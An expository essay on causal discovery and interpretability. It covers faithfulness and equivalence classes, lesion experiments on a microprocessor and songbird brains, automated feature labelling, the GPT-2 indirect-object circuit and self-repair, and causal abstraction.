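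The class for a chain contains one graph for each variable that could be the source, with all the arrows pointing away from it, so it has three members for a chain of three variables and fifty for a chain of fifty. When Kugler and colleagues ran an algorithm called FLOP on data from chains of fifty variables, it found the links but pointed the arrows at random. Another algorithm did better on these chains because it assumes that the effects are linear and the noise does not follow a bell curve. Under those assumptions, the shape of the noise carries information about which way the arrows point.

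### What the inference assumes

Even the conclusion that a graph belongs to a certain class depends on assumptions. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) and *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) between them list five standard ones:

- the *causal Markov condition*: given a variable's direct causes, nothing except its own effects provides further information about it;
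- *faithfulness*: the data contain no independences except those that follow from the arrows;
- *causal sufficiency*: no unmeasured variable is a common cause of measured ones;
- *acyclicity*: no variable affects itself by way of others;
- correct statistical decisions: the tests are right about which variables are independent.

A thermostat violates acyclicity, at least if the graph leaves out time. The boiler warms the hall, and the warmth causes the thermostat to switch off the boiler.

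A different heating system shows how faithfulness can fail. Some controllers measure the temperature outdoors and run the boiler harder on colder days. Suppose one does this so well that the extra heat exactly offsets the extra loss. A winter's records would then show the hall at 20 degrees however hard the boiler was working, apart from small changes when someone opened a window. An algorithm that assumed faithfulness would conclude that the boiler does not heat the hall. Switching the boiler off for an evening would reveal the error, because the hall would cool. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) develops methods that learn from interventions and can tolerate this kind of cancellation.

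Kugler and colleagues call faithfulness untestable, though they note that in many families of models it fails only for exceptional combinations of parameter values. Such combinations are unlikely to arise by chance, but engineers choose a regulator's parameters to make the effects cancel, and natural selection may have done something similar to kidneys. Observation alone is therefore a particularly poor way to check a label such as "thermostat".

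### Naming a hidden variable

Now suppose that M has no terminal, so the engineers can see only that X and Y match 74% of the time. One of them says that a hidden source inside the machine drives both. He may be right, but so far he has only named a possibility. X might instead affect Y directly, or Y might affect X. Even if there is a hidden source, the data don't determine how strongly it affects each terminal. It could match X 90% of the time and Y 80%, or the reverse, or each about 85%.

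The engineers could get better evidence by holding X on, and then Y. If neither affects the other, but they still match 74% of the time when left alone, something else probably connects them (unless someone recorded only certain cases). Even so, the engineers would not know whether that something was one part or twenty. Spearman and Thomson had the same problem with mental tests, whose results fit either one general ability or many small ones. To show that M is a real part, someone would have to detect or change it independently, as physiologists eventually did with ion channels.

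The observers can also conclude less if there may be hidden causes. Without hidden causes, equivalent graphs at least have the same direct links between variables. Jahn and colleagues show that when hidden causes are possible, a typical graph has exponentially many equivalents that differ even in which variables are directly linked.

### Testing a machine from outside

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore proved that experiments cannot always reveal a machine's starting state, and that they cannot reveal which machine it is. For any machine with a finite number of internal states and any finite set of experiments on it, there is another machine that would have given the same results but that some further experiment could tell apart from it.

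Fields (2012) explains in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* that the table of states an experimenter works out may be only part of a larger one. Suppose a box has a button and a lamp, and each press turns the lamp on or off. After a thousand presses, an engineer will probably conclude that the box has two states. But a box with a counter inside that disables the lamp after the thousandth press would have behaved identically so far. One more press would expose this counter, but not a counter that disables the lamp after two thousand presses. Observations can show that a system has at least a certain number of states, but never that it has no more.

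Fields adds that, despite Moore's result, anyone can still model the box with two states and design new tests on that basis, but they cannot assume that the model is complete. An engineer who knows that the box is too simple to have more than ten states can determine from nineteen presses how the lamp will behave from then on. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Automata, experiments with* reports that no procedure can identify every machine when the number of states is unknown, even if the starting state is fixed, although a large share of such machines can be identified.

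The two gearboxes in John Wentworth's essay *Gears vs Behavior* are even harder to tell apart. Moore's rival machines would differ in some further test, but a box with three gears and a box with five turn the wheel the same way however anyone moves the crank. Wentworth concludes that a model that describes the parts has to make predictions about the inside of the box as well as about the wheel. Opening the box could therefore show that such a model is false even if it is right about everything the wheel does.

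Predictions about the inside matter even to people who care only about the wheel. Wentworth imagines a switch on top of the box that disconnects the gears, which nobody has ever flipped. An algorithm trained on past movements has no information about what the switch does, but someone who can see the gears can work it out.

Evidence from outside a black box can rule out some interiors. If the box contained a heavy flywheel, the wheel's movement would depend on the crank's earlier movements as well as its current one. If the earlier movements make no difference, Wentworth infers that there is probably no flywheel, or only one that is small or disconnected from the wheel. This is a small example of causal discovery, and it requires an assumption like faithfulness, since another part could in principle cancel the flywheel's effect.

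Background knowledge can take the inference further. In the nineteenth century the astronomer Rudolf Wolf rolled a pair of dice 20,000 times and found them slightly biased. In 1979 the physicist E. T. Jaynes reasoned that the last cut in making a die would be the hardest to get even, so one axis might differ in length from the other two. He also expected the hollow pips to shift the centre of mass. The data fitted both ideas. The white die seemed slightly short between its 3 and its 4, which anyone who found it could check with calipers.

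Some of Wentworth's readers objected that each gear is a black box too, so models can only be more or less "gearsy". Wentworth accepted that every model leaves its smallest pieces unexplained, but answered that a model with one piece differs in kind from a model with two. A method that treats the whole system as one piece would work equally well on any other system, while a model with two pieces contains information about how this particular system divides up.

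Suppose a wall with a single gap divides a maze into a top half and a bottom half. Someone who knows this, and nothing about the paths in either half, still knows that every route from top to bottom goes through the gap. Wentworth's answer seems right about cases like this, but it assumes that the system divides where the model divides it. If the wall has a second gap, someone who wants to block the way will be worse off with the two-piece model than with no model at all.

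### Causal relevance and causal role

An experimenter with access to the inside of a system can intervene on its parts one at a time. If changing a part changes the system's behaviour, the part has *causal relevance*. The same experiment may not show the part's *causal role*, which is the particular job it does in producing the behaviour.

In the staircase circuit, the lamp should be on when exactly one of two switches is up. It goes wrong if either the OR gate or the inverter sticks in the "on" position. An experimenter who recorded only whether the lamp ever failed would learn only that both parts are relevant. But the stuck OR gate turns the lamp on when both switches are down, which shows that the gate normally keeps it off in that case. The stuck inverter turns the lamp on when both switches are up, so the inverter normally keeps it off then.

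Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend that researchers state what operation they think a part performs, then predict what will happen when they disturb it. The predictions should cover where and when the effects will appear, which later quantities will change and which will stay roughly the same.

### Experiments on a microprocessor

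Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the methods of neuroscience on a system that people already understand, the chip from an early Atari games console. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope, traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors and written a simulation accurate enough to run games. Jonas and Kording used three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours".

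"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reports an experiment that imitated brain lesions by forcing each of a chip's transistors in turn to stay on. A game counted as disabled if the chip failed to draw the game's first picture.

| Games lost | Transistors |
|---|---|
| all three | 1,560 |
| two | 200 |
| one | 186 |
| none | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

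By the usual reasoning, some of the 186 would be "*Donkey Kong* transistors". Jonas and Kording call this grossly misleading, because the transistors do simple jobs, such as forming part of a circuit that adds two binary digits, and none is specialised for a game. Presumably only some games need a certain operation before the first picture appears. The label "*Donkey Kong* transistor" would accurately describe the result of the experiment, but it would be a poor guide to what to expect from a fourth game.

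Methods that only observe the chip did no better. Jonas and Kording found a few transistors whose activity depended strongly on the brightness of the dot most recently drawn on the screen, much as some neurons in the visual system respond to particular sights. They knew from the chip's design that the five they showed had no direct connection to brightness.

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* applies Granger causality, a form of causal discovery, to a simulated chip running video games. The method counts one signal as a cause of another if the first signal's past improves predictions of the second's future. It correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers, affect the accumulator, where the chip collects its results. But in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers, and in *Donkey Kong* it linked two parts of the instruction decoder that work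 independently.

Jonas and Kording accept that brains differ from processors in many ways. The lesion experiment was also coarse, because testing whether a game starts groups together parts with very different jobs. They think lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as addition. They also say it would have helped to know beforehand that processors contain adders, because they could then have looked for one.

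### Songbirds that recovered their songs

Intervening on part of a brain is further complicated because the rest of the brain responds. A male zebra finch learns a courtship song when young and then repeats it with little change. A brain area called HVC seems to generate the song's timing and receives input from a smaller area called Nif. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, silenced Nif in five birds with a drug. The birds usually sang within 20 minutes, but their songs were badly degraded and resembled the babbling of young birds. Injecting the same dose just above Nif had no such effect.

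Birds can sing much the same song without Nif, even though this result looks like good evidence that Nif helps to produce it. When Otchy and his colleagues permanently destroyed Nif in five other birds, the birds began singing again two days later, with songs much like their old ones. They had not sung in between, so they could not have relearned the songs by practice.

To find out what happened during the gap, the researchers destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of Nif on that side, HVC activity fell sharply at once, and some of the first songs afterwards were severely degraded. Both the activity and the song returned to normal over the next few days, and the timing of the activity recovered mainly at night. HVC had probably come to depend on steady excitation from Nif, and its neurons probably adjusted when that excitation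 stopped.

Otchy and his colleagues call a part *permissive* if the behaviour fails when the part is suddenly removed, even though it provides no essential information. They call a part *instructive* if it provides information or computation that the system cannot get elsewhere. A radio's power supply is permissive, because cutting it stops the music even though it doesn't carry the tune. Each bird has its own song, so a bird without Nif could hardly have sung the same song two days later if Nif had stored an essential part of it. Later work supports the view that Nif is permissive. According to *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, brief light stimulation of Nif's connections to HVC during singing did not disrupt the song in four birds.

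A graph with arrows from Nif to HVC and from HVC to the song would be correct throughout the first experiment. It would also be correct if Nif held the melody, so the arrow from Nif cannot justify a label such as "song memory".

The same researchers found a similar pattern in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing part of the motor cortex badly disrupted the skill, but rats that had permanently lost the motor cortex could still perform it when tested several days later. *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (Reardon, 2015) reports that Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of controlling neurons with light, was not surprised. He pointed out that the brain works on several time scales, so any one manipulation may show only part of what is happening.

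Permanent lesions don't always give the right answer. A behaviour may survive the loss of a part because another part can do the same job. *Methods matter* describes two areas of the primate brain that can both trigger rapid eye movements. Losing either one causes only temporary difficulty, but losing both causes lasting difficulty. Recovery also doesn't prove that a part's role was merely permissive. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted many of the inhibitory neurons in HVC. The song was severely disrupted for 30 to 90 days but eventually became very similar to the original. The finches without Nif are better evidence of a permissive role because they recovered quickly and without practice.

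Combining interventions can also show how parts depend on each other. Hu and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment on mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, the activity of neurons on both sides of the front of the brain predicted which movement the mouse would make. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly returned to the right pattern. When they silenced both sides, the pattern did not return before the wait ended. Either side could apparently maintain the plan by itself and restore it in the other.

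## Names given to the parts of neural networks

An artificial neural network is a program, so researchers can read or change any number in it. They can also undo a change and try again, unlike an experimenter who has destroyed part of a bird's brain. Researchers have used this access to name hundreds of thousands of parts.

Most of these parts belong to language models. A language model takes in text as a series of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score, or *logit*. A higher logit means a higher probability. At each position in the text, the model keeps a long list of numbers, the *residual stream*, which every layer reads and adds to. A *neuron* is one number that a layer computes from the stream at a single position. An *attention head* gives most of its weight to certain earlier tokens and writes information about them into the stream at the current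 position.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also train *sparse autoencoders*, small extra networks that approximate a layer's activity *x* as

*x* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ.

The *d*s are fixed directions, each called a sparse-autoencoder feature, and almost all of the *z*s are zero for any given token. For example, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 73,728 features to describe 2,304 numbers in one model, with between 80 and 320 features active at a time. Researchers often call single neurons "features" as well.

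### How a feature gets its label

There are too many features to label by hand, so researchers use language models to label them. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI labelled about 300,000 neurons in the model GPT-2 XL this way.

1. Run the network on a large body of text and collect the excerpts that activate the neuron most.
2. Show these excerpts to a language model (they used GPT-4) and ask for a short description of what activates the neuron.
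3. Give a language model only the description and some excerpts, and ask it to predict how active the neuron will be on each token.
4. Score the description by the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

Other researchers use scores that take less compute. In a test called *fuzzing*, a language model receives excerpts with some tokens marked and uses the feature's label to predict whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate it.

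These scores test a description of when the feature is active, not of what the network does with it. Someone who recorded the clicks from the box in the hall might learn to predict them perfectly from the temperature and still not know whether the boiler responded to them.

### Errors in high-scoring labels

A label can also score highly and be wrong about when the neuron is active. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, describe a neuron that responds only to "2000" but is labelled "years 2000 and 2001". Bills and colleagues scored each label on ten excerpts, five that strongly activated the neuron and five chosen at random. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", there is only about a 0.5% chance that the five random excerpts will reveal the mistake.

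Huang and her colleagues tested neuron labels on sentences written for the purpose. They took 300 neurons at random from the 1,700 or so whose labels had scored at least 0.8. On average, only 64% of the words and phrases that a label covered activated its neuron, and the label covered only 50% of the words and phrases that activated the neuron. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", and also to something in a sentence about Philadelphia. The labels were still far better than labels taken from other neurons, which hardly ever fitted.

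To find out whether the model used the neurons as their labels suggested, Huang and colleagues copied neuron activity from one sentence to another. A model should complete "The year after 2000 is" with 2001, and "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If certain neurons represent the year, copying their values from the first sentence while the model processes the second should make it answer 2001. Their tasks involved numbers, verb tenses and capital cities.

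On most tasks, swapping the neurons that the labels picked out worked about as well as swapping the same number of random neurons. Labels about numbers did better than chance, but choosing neurons directly by their activity on the relevant tokens worked much better.

Single neurons may be the wrong parts to label. The researchers found no task in which swapping just one neuron changed the answer, so even a perfect label might have failed a test on the one neuron it described. But this can't be the whole problem, because choosing groups of neurons from the same layers by their activity succeeded.

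### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made untrained copies of language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters by replacing the trained parameters with random numbers of the same average size and spread. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activity of the copies and the originals, and scored the labels given to 100 features from each autoencoder.

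In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. But the scores fell close to chance in a control where the researchers gave a token a new random list of numbers each time it occurred.

The control suggests that labels can succeed on a random network because a word normally enters the network as the same numbers every time, so an autoencoder can find a direction that responds to it. One feature from an untrained model responded to the word "papers", and its label described the word in academic, legal and other contexts. The label reasonably describes when the feature is active, but it could not help to explain any ability of the model, because the model had not learned to predict anything from the word.

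Other labels were poor even as descriptions. A feature in one of the random models responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but its label was about people or entities that possess something or have authority over it.

Heap and colleagues found that features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, and some of these features still had accurate labels. In random models, features that responded to more varied tokens tended to have worse labels. The scores also separated trained from random networks better when the models were small. They do not conclude that features from trained networks are meaningless. The result is therefore a reason to distrust a high average score, but some of the labels that contribute to it may still be accurate.

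Korznikov and colleagues used trained language models but kept parts of the autoencoder at or near their random starting values. Labels for the resulting features scored 0.87, against 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. On a test of editing what the model knows, the constrained autoencoders scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72, so a test can include an intervention and still fail to distinguish the two.

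In one version, however, each direction could turn by up to about 37 degrees from its starting point. This leaves room for learning, so the similar scores do not show that the directions are arbitrary. For a more direct test, the researchers generated artificial activity from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained four kinds of autoencoder on it. All four reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%.

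### Labels based on effects

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, labelled features by their effect on the model's output. One of their methods calculates which tokens a feature's direction would promote if the model converted it straight into logits. Another sets the feature to a high value while the model reads 32 random passages, then records which logits change most. In both cases, a language model turns the list of tokens into a label.

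They tested these labels and the usual kind in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the label and five that should not. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. For the output test, they amplified the feature while the model wrote text, and did the same with two other features. A language model then had to pick which of the three texts matched the label, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

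Labels based on activating texts usually did better on the input test, while labels based on effects usually did better on the output test. For one set of features in the model Gemma-2, the usual labels passed the output test 49% of the time, compared with 57% for labels from the first new method. Combining both kinds of information generally worked best.

A label based on what activates a feature and a label based on the feature's effects can both be right and have little in common. One feature was active on text about business and competition, but amplifying it made the model write about war. Together, the two descriptions suggest that the feature promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". The researchers compared the two labels for 100 features whose labels had passed both tests. They judged 41 pairs similar and 13 unrelated. In 23 pairs, the labels described different aspects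 of the feature that made sense together, and in the remaining 23, the label based on effects was more general than the one based on activation.

Setting a feature to a high value is an intervention, so it can show that the feature is causally relevant. But the value may be higher than the feature ever reaches without intervention, in which case the resulting text may not reveal the feature's normal causal role. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also found their output test fairly noisy.

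Researchers may intervene on something other than the system they want to explain. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, built a monitor that reads a language model's features and predicts whether the model needs to use a tool, such as a search for market data. They switched off the features that mattered most and checked whether the monitor's prediction changed. As they point out, this test shows what the monitor depends on, not what causes the model to use a tool.

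### Automatic labels for attribution graphs

A label for one feature leaves out how that feature works with others. An *attribution graph* shows which parts of a network contributed to a particular output and how they affected one another. People used to sort the parts into groups and name the groups by hand, which could take an hour or two per graph.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the description of neurons. For each one, it estimates how much each earlier token contributed to the neuron's activity and how much the neuron contributed to each likely next token. It groups neurons with similar profiles, and language models then describe each group's inputs and outputs.

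The researchers compared these automatic descriptions with an expert's for eight groups that people had already picked out. For inputs, the average scores were nearly equal, at 0.774 for the automatic descriptions and 0.779 for the expert's. For outputs, the automatic descriptions scored 0.812 and the expert's 0.648. The comparison somewhat favored the automatic descriptions, because the language model wrote 20 for each group and the researchers kept the highest-scoring one.

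The interventions by Arora and colleagues are better evidence. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Llama 3.1 8B gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. When they set the neurons in a group labelled "Dallas Texas" to zero, this fell to 52.7%, and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Removing a group labelled "capital city first token" made the model answer "Texas" instead, with a probability of 93.4%. These results fit an account in which the model first identifies the state and then its capital. The two interventions shifted probability toward different wrong answers, which suggests that the groups have different roles, since removing either could have had the same effect if both were merely important to the answer.

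In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave a language model a description of each feature and asked it to group the features and name the groups. In 97 of 100 questions about capitals, it produced a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas. The language model's input also included the question and the most likely answers, which may have revealed the intermediate step. But suppressing these groups made the right answer less likely and amplifying them made it more likely, so the groups were not just guesses.

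The method ignores where features are in the network and how they influence one another. Patel and colleagues found that its labels for arithmetic were too coarse to capture structure that other researchers had already identified. Many features in a network that adds could accurately be labeled "numbers", but that label would not show how the network adds.

### The indirect-object circuit

A *circuit* is a set of connected network components that researchers propose as the mechanism of one behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The circuit is for completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the indirect object, "Mary". The model gives the indirect object a higher probability than the subject 99.3% of the time. The indirect object's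 logit is 3.56 higher on average, which corresponds to being about 35 times as probable.

Wang and his colleagues propose that the model finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the other. They assign this work to 26 heads in seven classes. (The "S" in "S-Inhibition" stands for "subject".)

| Class | Position where it acts | Proposed job |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | word after the first "John" | record that "John" came just before |
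| Duplicate Token | second "John" | signal that "John" occurred earlier, and where |
| Induction | second "John" | give the same signal by another route |
| S-Inhibition | last word | turn the Name Movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name Mover | last word | attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | last word | attend to a name and lower its logit |
| Backup Name Mover | last word | copy the name if the Name Movers are out of action |

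They found these heads by working backwards from the output with a method they call *path patching*. They ran the model on the original sentence but replaced one head's output along one route with its output for a sentence with three different names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Tom gave a drink to". If the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" shrank, the head must have been sending useful information along that route.

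Patching the direct routes to the output identified three heads that strongly favoured "Mary". This didn't justify calling them Name Movers, since a head could also favour "Mary" by suppressing "John". The three heads gave "Mary" an average attention of 0.59, and the more attention they gave a name, the more they raised its logit. The researchers then calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. More than 95% of the time, that name was among the five tokens the head promoted most, compared with under 20% for an average head.

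Patching two other heads instead made the preference for "Mary" stronger. These heads attend to names in the same way but lower the logits of those names. The researchers speculated that these Negative Name Movers keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

Next, the researchers looked for what directs the Name Movers' attention. A head's attention is set by comparing a *query* from the current position with a *key* from each earlier position. The researchers patched the routes into the Name Movers' queries and identified four heads that influence them. When they patched all four, the Name Movers attended more to the first "John", so they named the four heads "S-Inhibition". Experiments with altered sentences showed that these heads pass on both the repeated name and the position where it first occurred, and that the position matters more.

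Four further heads supply the S-Inhibition heads with information. Two of them attend from the second "John" back to the first. They also attend to earlier occurrences of a token in random sequences, so the researchers called them Duplicate Token Heads. The other two attend to the word after the first "John", which is how a known kind of head, the induction head, behaves. After a sequence such as "A B … A", an induction head attends to B and predicts that it will come next. To do this it relies on a Previous Token Head, which has recorded at B that A came before. (The full circuit has three more heads of the duplicate and induction kinds.)

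In this circuit, the S-Inhibition heads use the induction heads' output to locate the first "John", so the induction heads do not seem to be predicting the next word. A head can therefore have different functions in Cummins's sense, depending on which of the model's capacities someone is explaining.

To test the whole account, the researchers replaced the activity of all the heads outside the circuit with averages. The circuit alone kept 87% of the original difference between the two logits. They also predicted that if the model works by detecting repeated names, a second mention of Mary should cause more errors. When they added sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one, the model favored the wrong name in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John had no such effect.

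The circuit did worse on a test of completeness. If it were complete, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model would have similar effects. The effects were similar for heads chosen at random or by class, but a search found sets of heads for which the results differed by up to 3.09 logits.

The circuit is now so widely known that finding it again is a poor test of an automatic system, which may have memorized the heads' usual names. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit's heads and their functions by citing the "canonical" heads from published work, and wrongly credits that work to Anthropic.

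### Backup heads and self-repair

When Wang and his colleagues knocked out all three Name Movers at once, the preference for "Mary" fell by only 5% because other heads took over. The researchers picked the eight with the largest direct effect on the output after the knockout and called them Backup Name Movers. Before the knockout, four of these heads had resembled weaker Name Movers, but others had behaved differently. One, for instance, had paid more attention to the first "John" and copied that.

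GPT-2 compensates within a single run, without further training, whereas the finches without Nif took days to recover their songs. Wang and colleagues suggested that the cause was *dropout*, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so it learns to work without them. If so, "backup" might be the heads' function in the design sense, because training would have kept them to fill in when other parts are switched off.

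Later work made the name "backup" look less apt. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the compensation to the two Negative Name Movers, which lower the logit of a name that earlier heads have promoted. When the Name Movers are removed, these heads lower it less, which compensates for part of the loss without any head taking over the Name Movers' job. For example, if one head adds 1.0 to the logit of "Mary" and this causes a later head to subtract 0.7, the net effect is 0.3. Removing the first head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

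Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied this compensation, or *self-repair*, in several families of models on ordinary text. They measured how much a head adds directly to the correct token's logit and how much that logit falls when they replace the head's output with its output from unrelated text. Self-repair is the difference, so if a head adds 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in many heads in the later layers, but it was usually partial and varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

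Perhaps 30% of the self-repair came from layer normalisation, a step that rescales the residual stream before the model computes its logits. Removing a head's output tends to make the numbers in the stream smaller. The model then divides them by a smaller amount, which magnifies the other heads' outputs. This is a side effect of arithmetic, so it would be odd to call it the function of any component.

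The Backup Name Movers raise the logit of "Mary" after a knockout, but Rushing and Nanda report that these heads also move names in ordinary text without a knockout. They do so on the indirect-object task, too, if they receive the input that the Name Movers normally get. This suggests that both classes can do much the same job, and that the earlier heads usually do it first and somehow mark it as done. Rushing and Nanda consider this speculative, and note that induction heads and Previous Token Heads don't seem to have substitutes.

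Self-repair makes it harder to measure how much a part contributes. Someone who had only removed the Name Movers would have concluded that they hardly matter. Path patching found them because it measured their direct effect on the output. Rushing and Nanda think most circuit research can still work despite partial self-repair, since researchers usually need to know only which heads are important, but they may wrongly include or exclude borderline heads.

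### Function and mechanism in the circuit

The three steps (finding the names, discarding the repeated one and outputting the other) are a functional analysis of the task. Each step is simpler than the original task and different from the others, and it is easy to see why doing them in order gives the right name. A simple program could follow the same steps without any attention heads.

The account of the Name Movers describes part of a mechanism by identifying particular heads, what directs their attention, what they write and which later computation uses it. The first patching result showed only that these heads favour "Mary". The copying test examines the heads' own parameters to check whether they can copy names in general. They might have favoured "Mary" without that ability, so "these heads move names" is a further claim that could have been false.

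Other parts of the account are closer to a mechanism sketch. Wang and his colleagues don't know why the S-Inhibition heads attend where they do, or how the induction heads' output comes to signal position. They did not check how the Duplicate Token Heads detect matching tokens. "Duplicate Token Head" is therefore still mostly a functional label, although the heads' location is known and there is good evidence about when the label applies.

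The patching experiments replaced one set of names with another, which left in place whatever makes the model predict a name at all. The circuit therefore explains why the model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John", but not why it predicts a name instead of, say, "the". The correct name gets an average probability of only 49%, so much of the probability goes to other words.

Even the choice between the names depends on parts that the account leaves out. The model also has layers of neurons between the layers of attention heads, which the researchers did not analyse. Knocking out any one of these neuron layers except the first did little harm, but knocking out all of the later ones together left the model unable to do the task. The neurons may only supply steady background input that the heads need, as Nif seems to do for HVC, or they may perform some of the functions that the account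 assigns to the heads.

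## When several functional accounts fit the same network

Wang and his colleagues proposed an account of how GPT-2 picks the right name, and it passed most of their tests. How strongly those results support the account depends partly on how many other accounts would also have passed. Researchers have since looked for rival accounts. They often use a theory called *causal abstraction* to decide whether an account fits a network.

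### Matching an algorithm to a network

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that in one sense people already know all the low-level causal facts about a neural network, since they can look up every weight and work through the arithmetic. They usually lack a simpler description that they can understand. Causal abstraction tests whether such a description is faithful. Roughly, an algorithm faithfully describes a network if intervening on a step of the algorithm always gives the same result as the matching intervention on the network.

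Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write this as

*τ*(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_*ω*(*i*)).

Here *L* is the network, *H* is the algorithm and *i* is an intervention on the network. The map *τ* translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and *ω* translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. On the left, someone intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, they translate the intervention and run the algorithm with it. The two sides must agree for every intervention that the maps cover.

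*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) observes that this agreement does not show where in the network each step of the algorithm takes place. A stricter version, *constructive* abstraction, gives each variable in the algorithm its own group of neurons. Suppose a network receives two numbers. One neuron computes the first minus the second, another computes the second minus the first, and both replace negative results with zero. For 5 and 3 they give 2 and 0, and for 4 and 4 they both give 0. Together, the two neurons correspond to the variable "the numbers are equal", although neither does alone.

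Neurons in trained networks often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers redescribe a layer's activity in new coordinates before they look for the variables. They call this redescription an *alignment map*. The simplest useful kind is a rotation, which is like turning the axes of a graph without moving the points.

### Swapping the carry in an addition

Researchers test a proposed match with *interchange interventions*. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes these as taking activity that a network produced for one input and inserting it into the same network while it processes another.

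Suppose someone labels part of a language model "carry" because they think the model adds two-digit numbers the way children learn to. For 27 + 64, the ones digits add up to 11, so the algorithm writes 1 and carries 1. The tens digits add up to 8, and the carry raises this to 9, so the answer is 91. Adding 18 + 11 requires no carry. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses these two sums to illustrate the following test.

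1. Run the model on 18 + 11 and record the activity of the part labelled "carry".
2. Run it on 27 + 64, but overwrite that part with the recorded activity and leave everything else alone.
3. Make the matching change in the algorithm, by setting the carry for 27 + 64 to 0. The algorithm now gives 81.
4. Check whether the model also gives 81.

Other labels for the same part would lead to different predictions.

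| What the part holds | Answer to 27 + 64 after the swap |
|---|---|
| the carry | 81 |
| the total of the ones digits | 89 |
| the total of the tens digits | 31 |
| the whole answer | 29 |
| nothing that the model uses | 91 |

This test is much stricter than removing the part and seeing whether the model makes mistakes, which would not distinguish between the first four labels. A single swap could still give 81 for some other reason, so researchers try many pairs of inputs. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines *interchange intervention accuracy* as the proportion of swaps for which the algorithm and the network give the same output.

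### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether more than one explanation can pass tests like these. They trained a network to do what the staircase circuit does, which is to output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could test every circuit in it.

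Eighty-five circuits still did the task perfectly without the rest of the network. A search for ways to label their neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, found an average of about 536 per circuit, or 45,543 in total. In each labeling, every neuron's label had to be consistent with the labels of the neurons that feed into it.

One neuron can fit several logic gates, depending on which levels of activity we choose to count as "on". Suppose a neuron's activity is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if any activity above 0.5 counts as "on", and an AND gate if the threshold is 1.5.

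Méloux and his colleagues also worked in the other direction, from an algorithm to the neurons that might carry it out. They tried two algorithms. The first, used in the staircase circuit, checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. The second checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and gives 1 if either check succeeds. Both algorithms matched the network with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, and there were 159 ways to map them onto its neurons.

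Larger networks had more competing explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These counts are too low, because the researchers had to skip the larger circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity.

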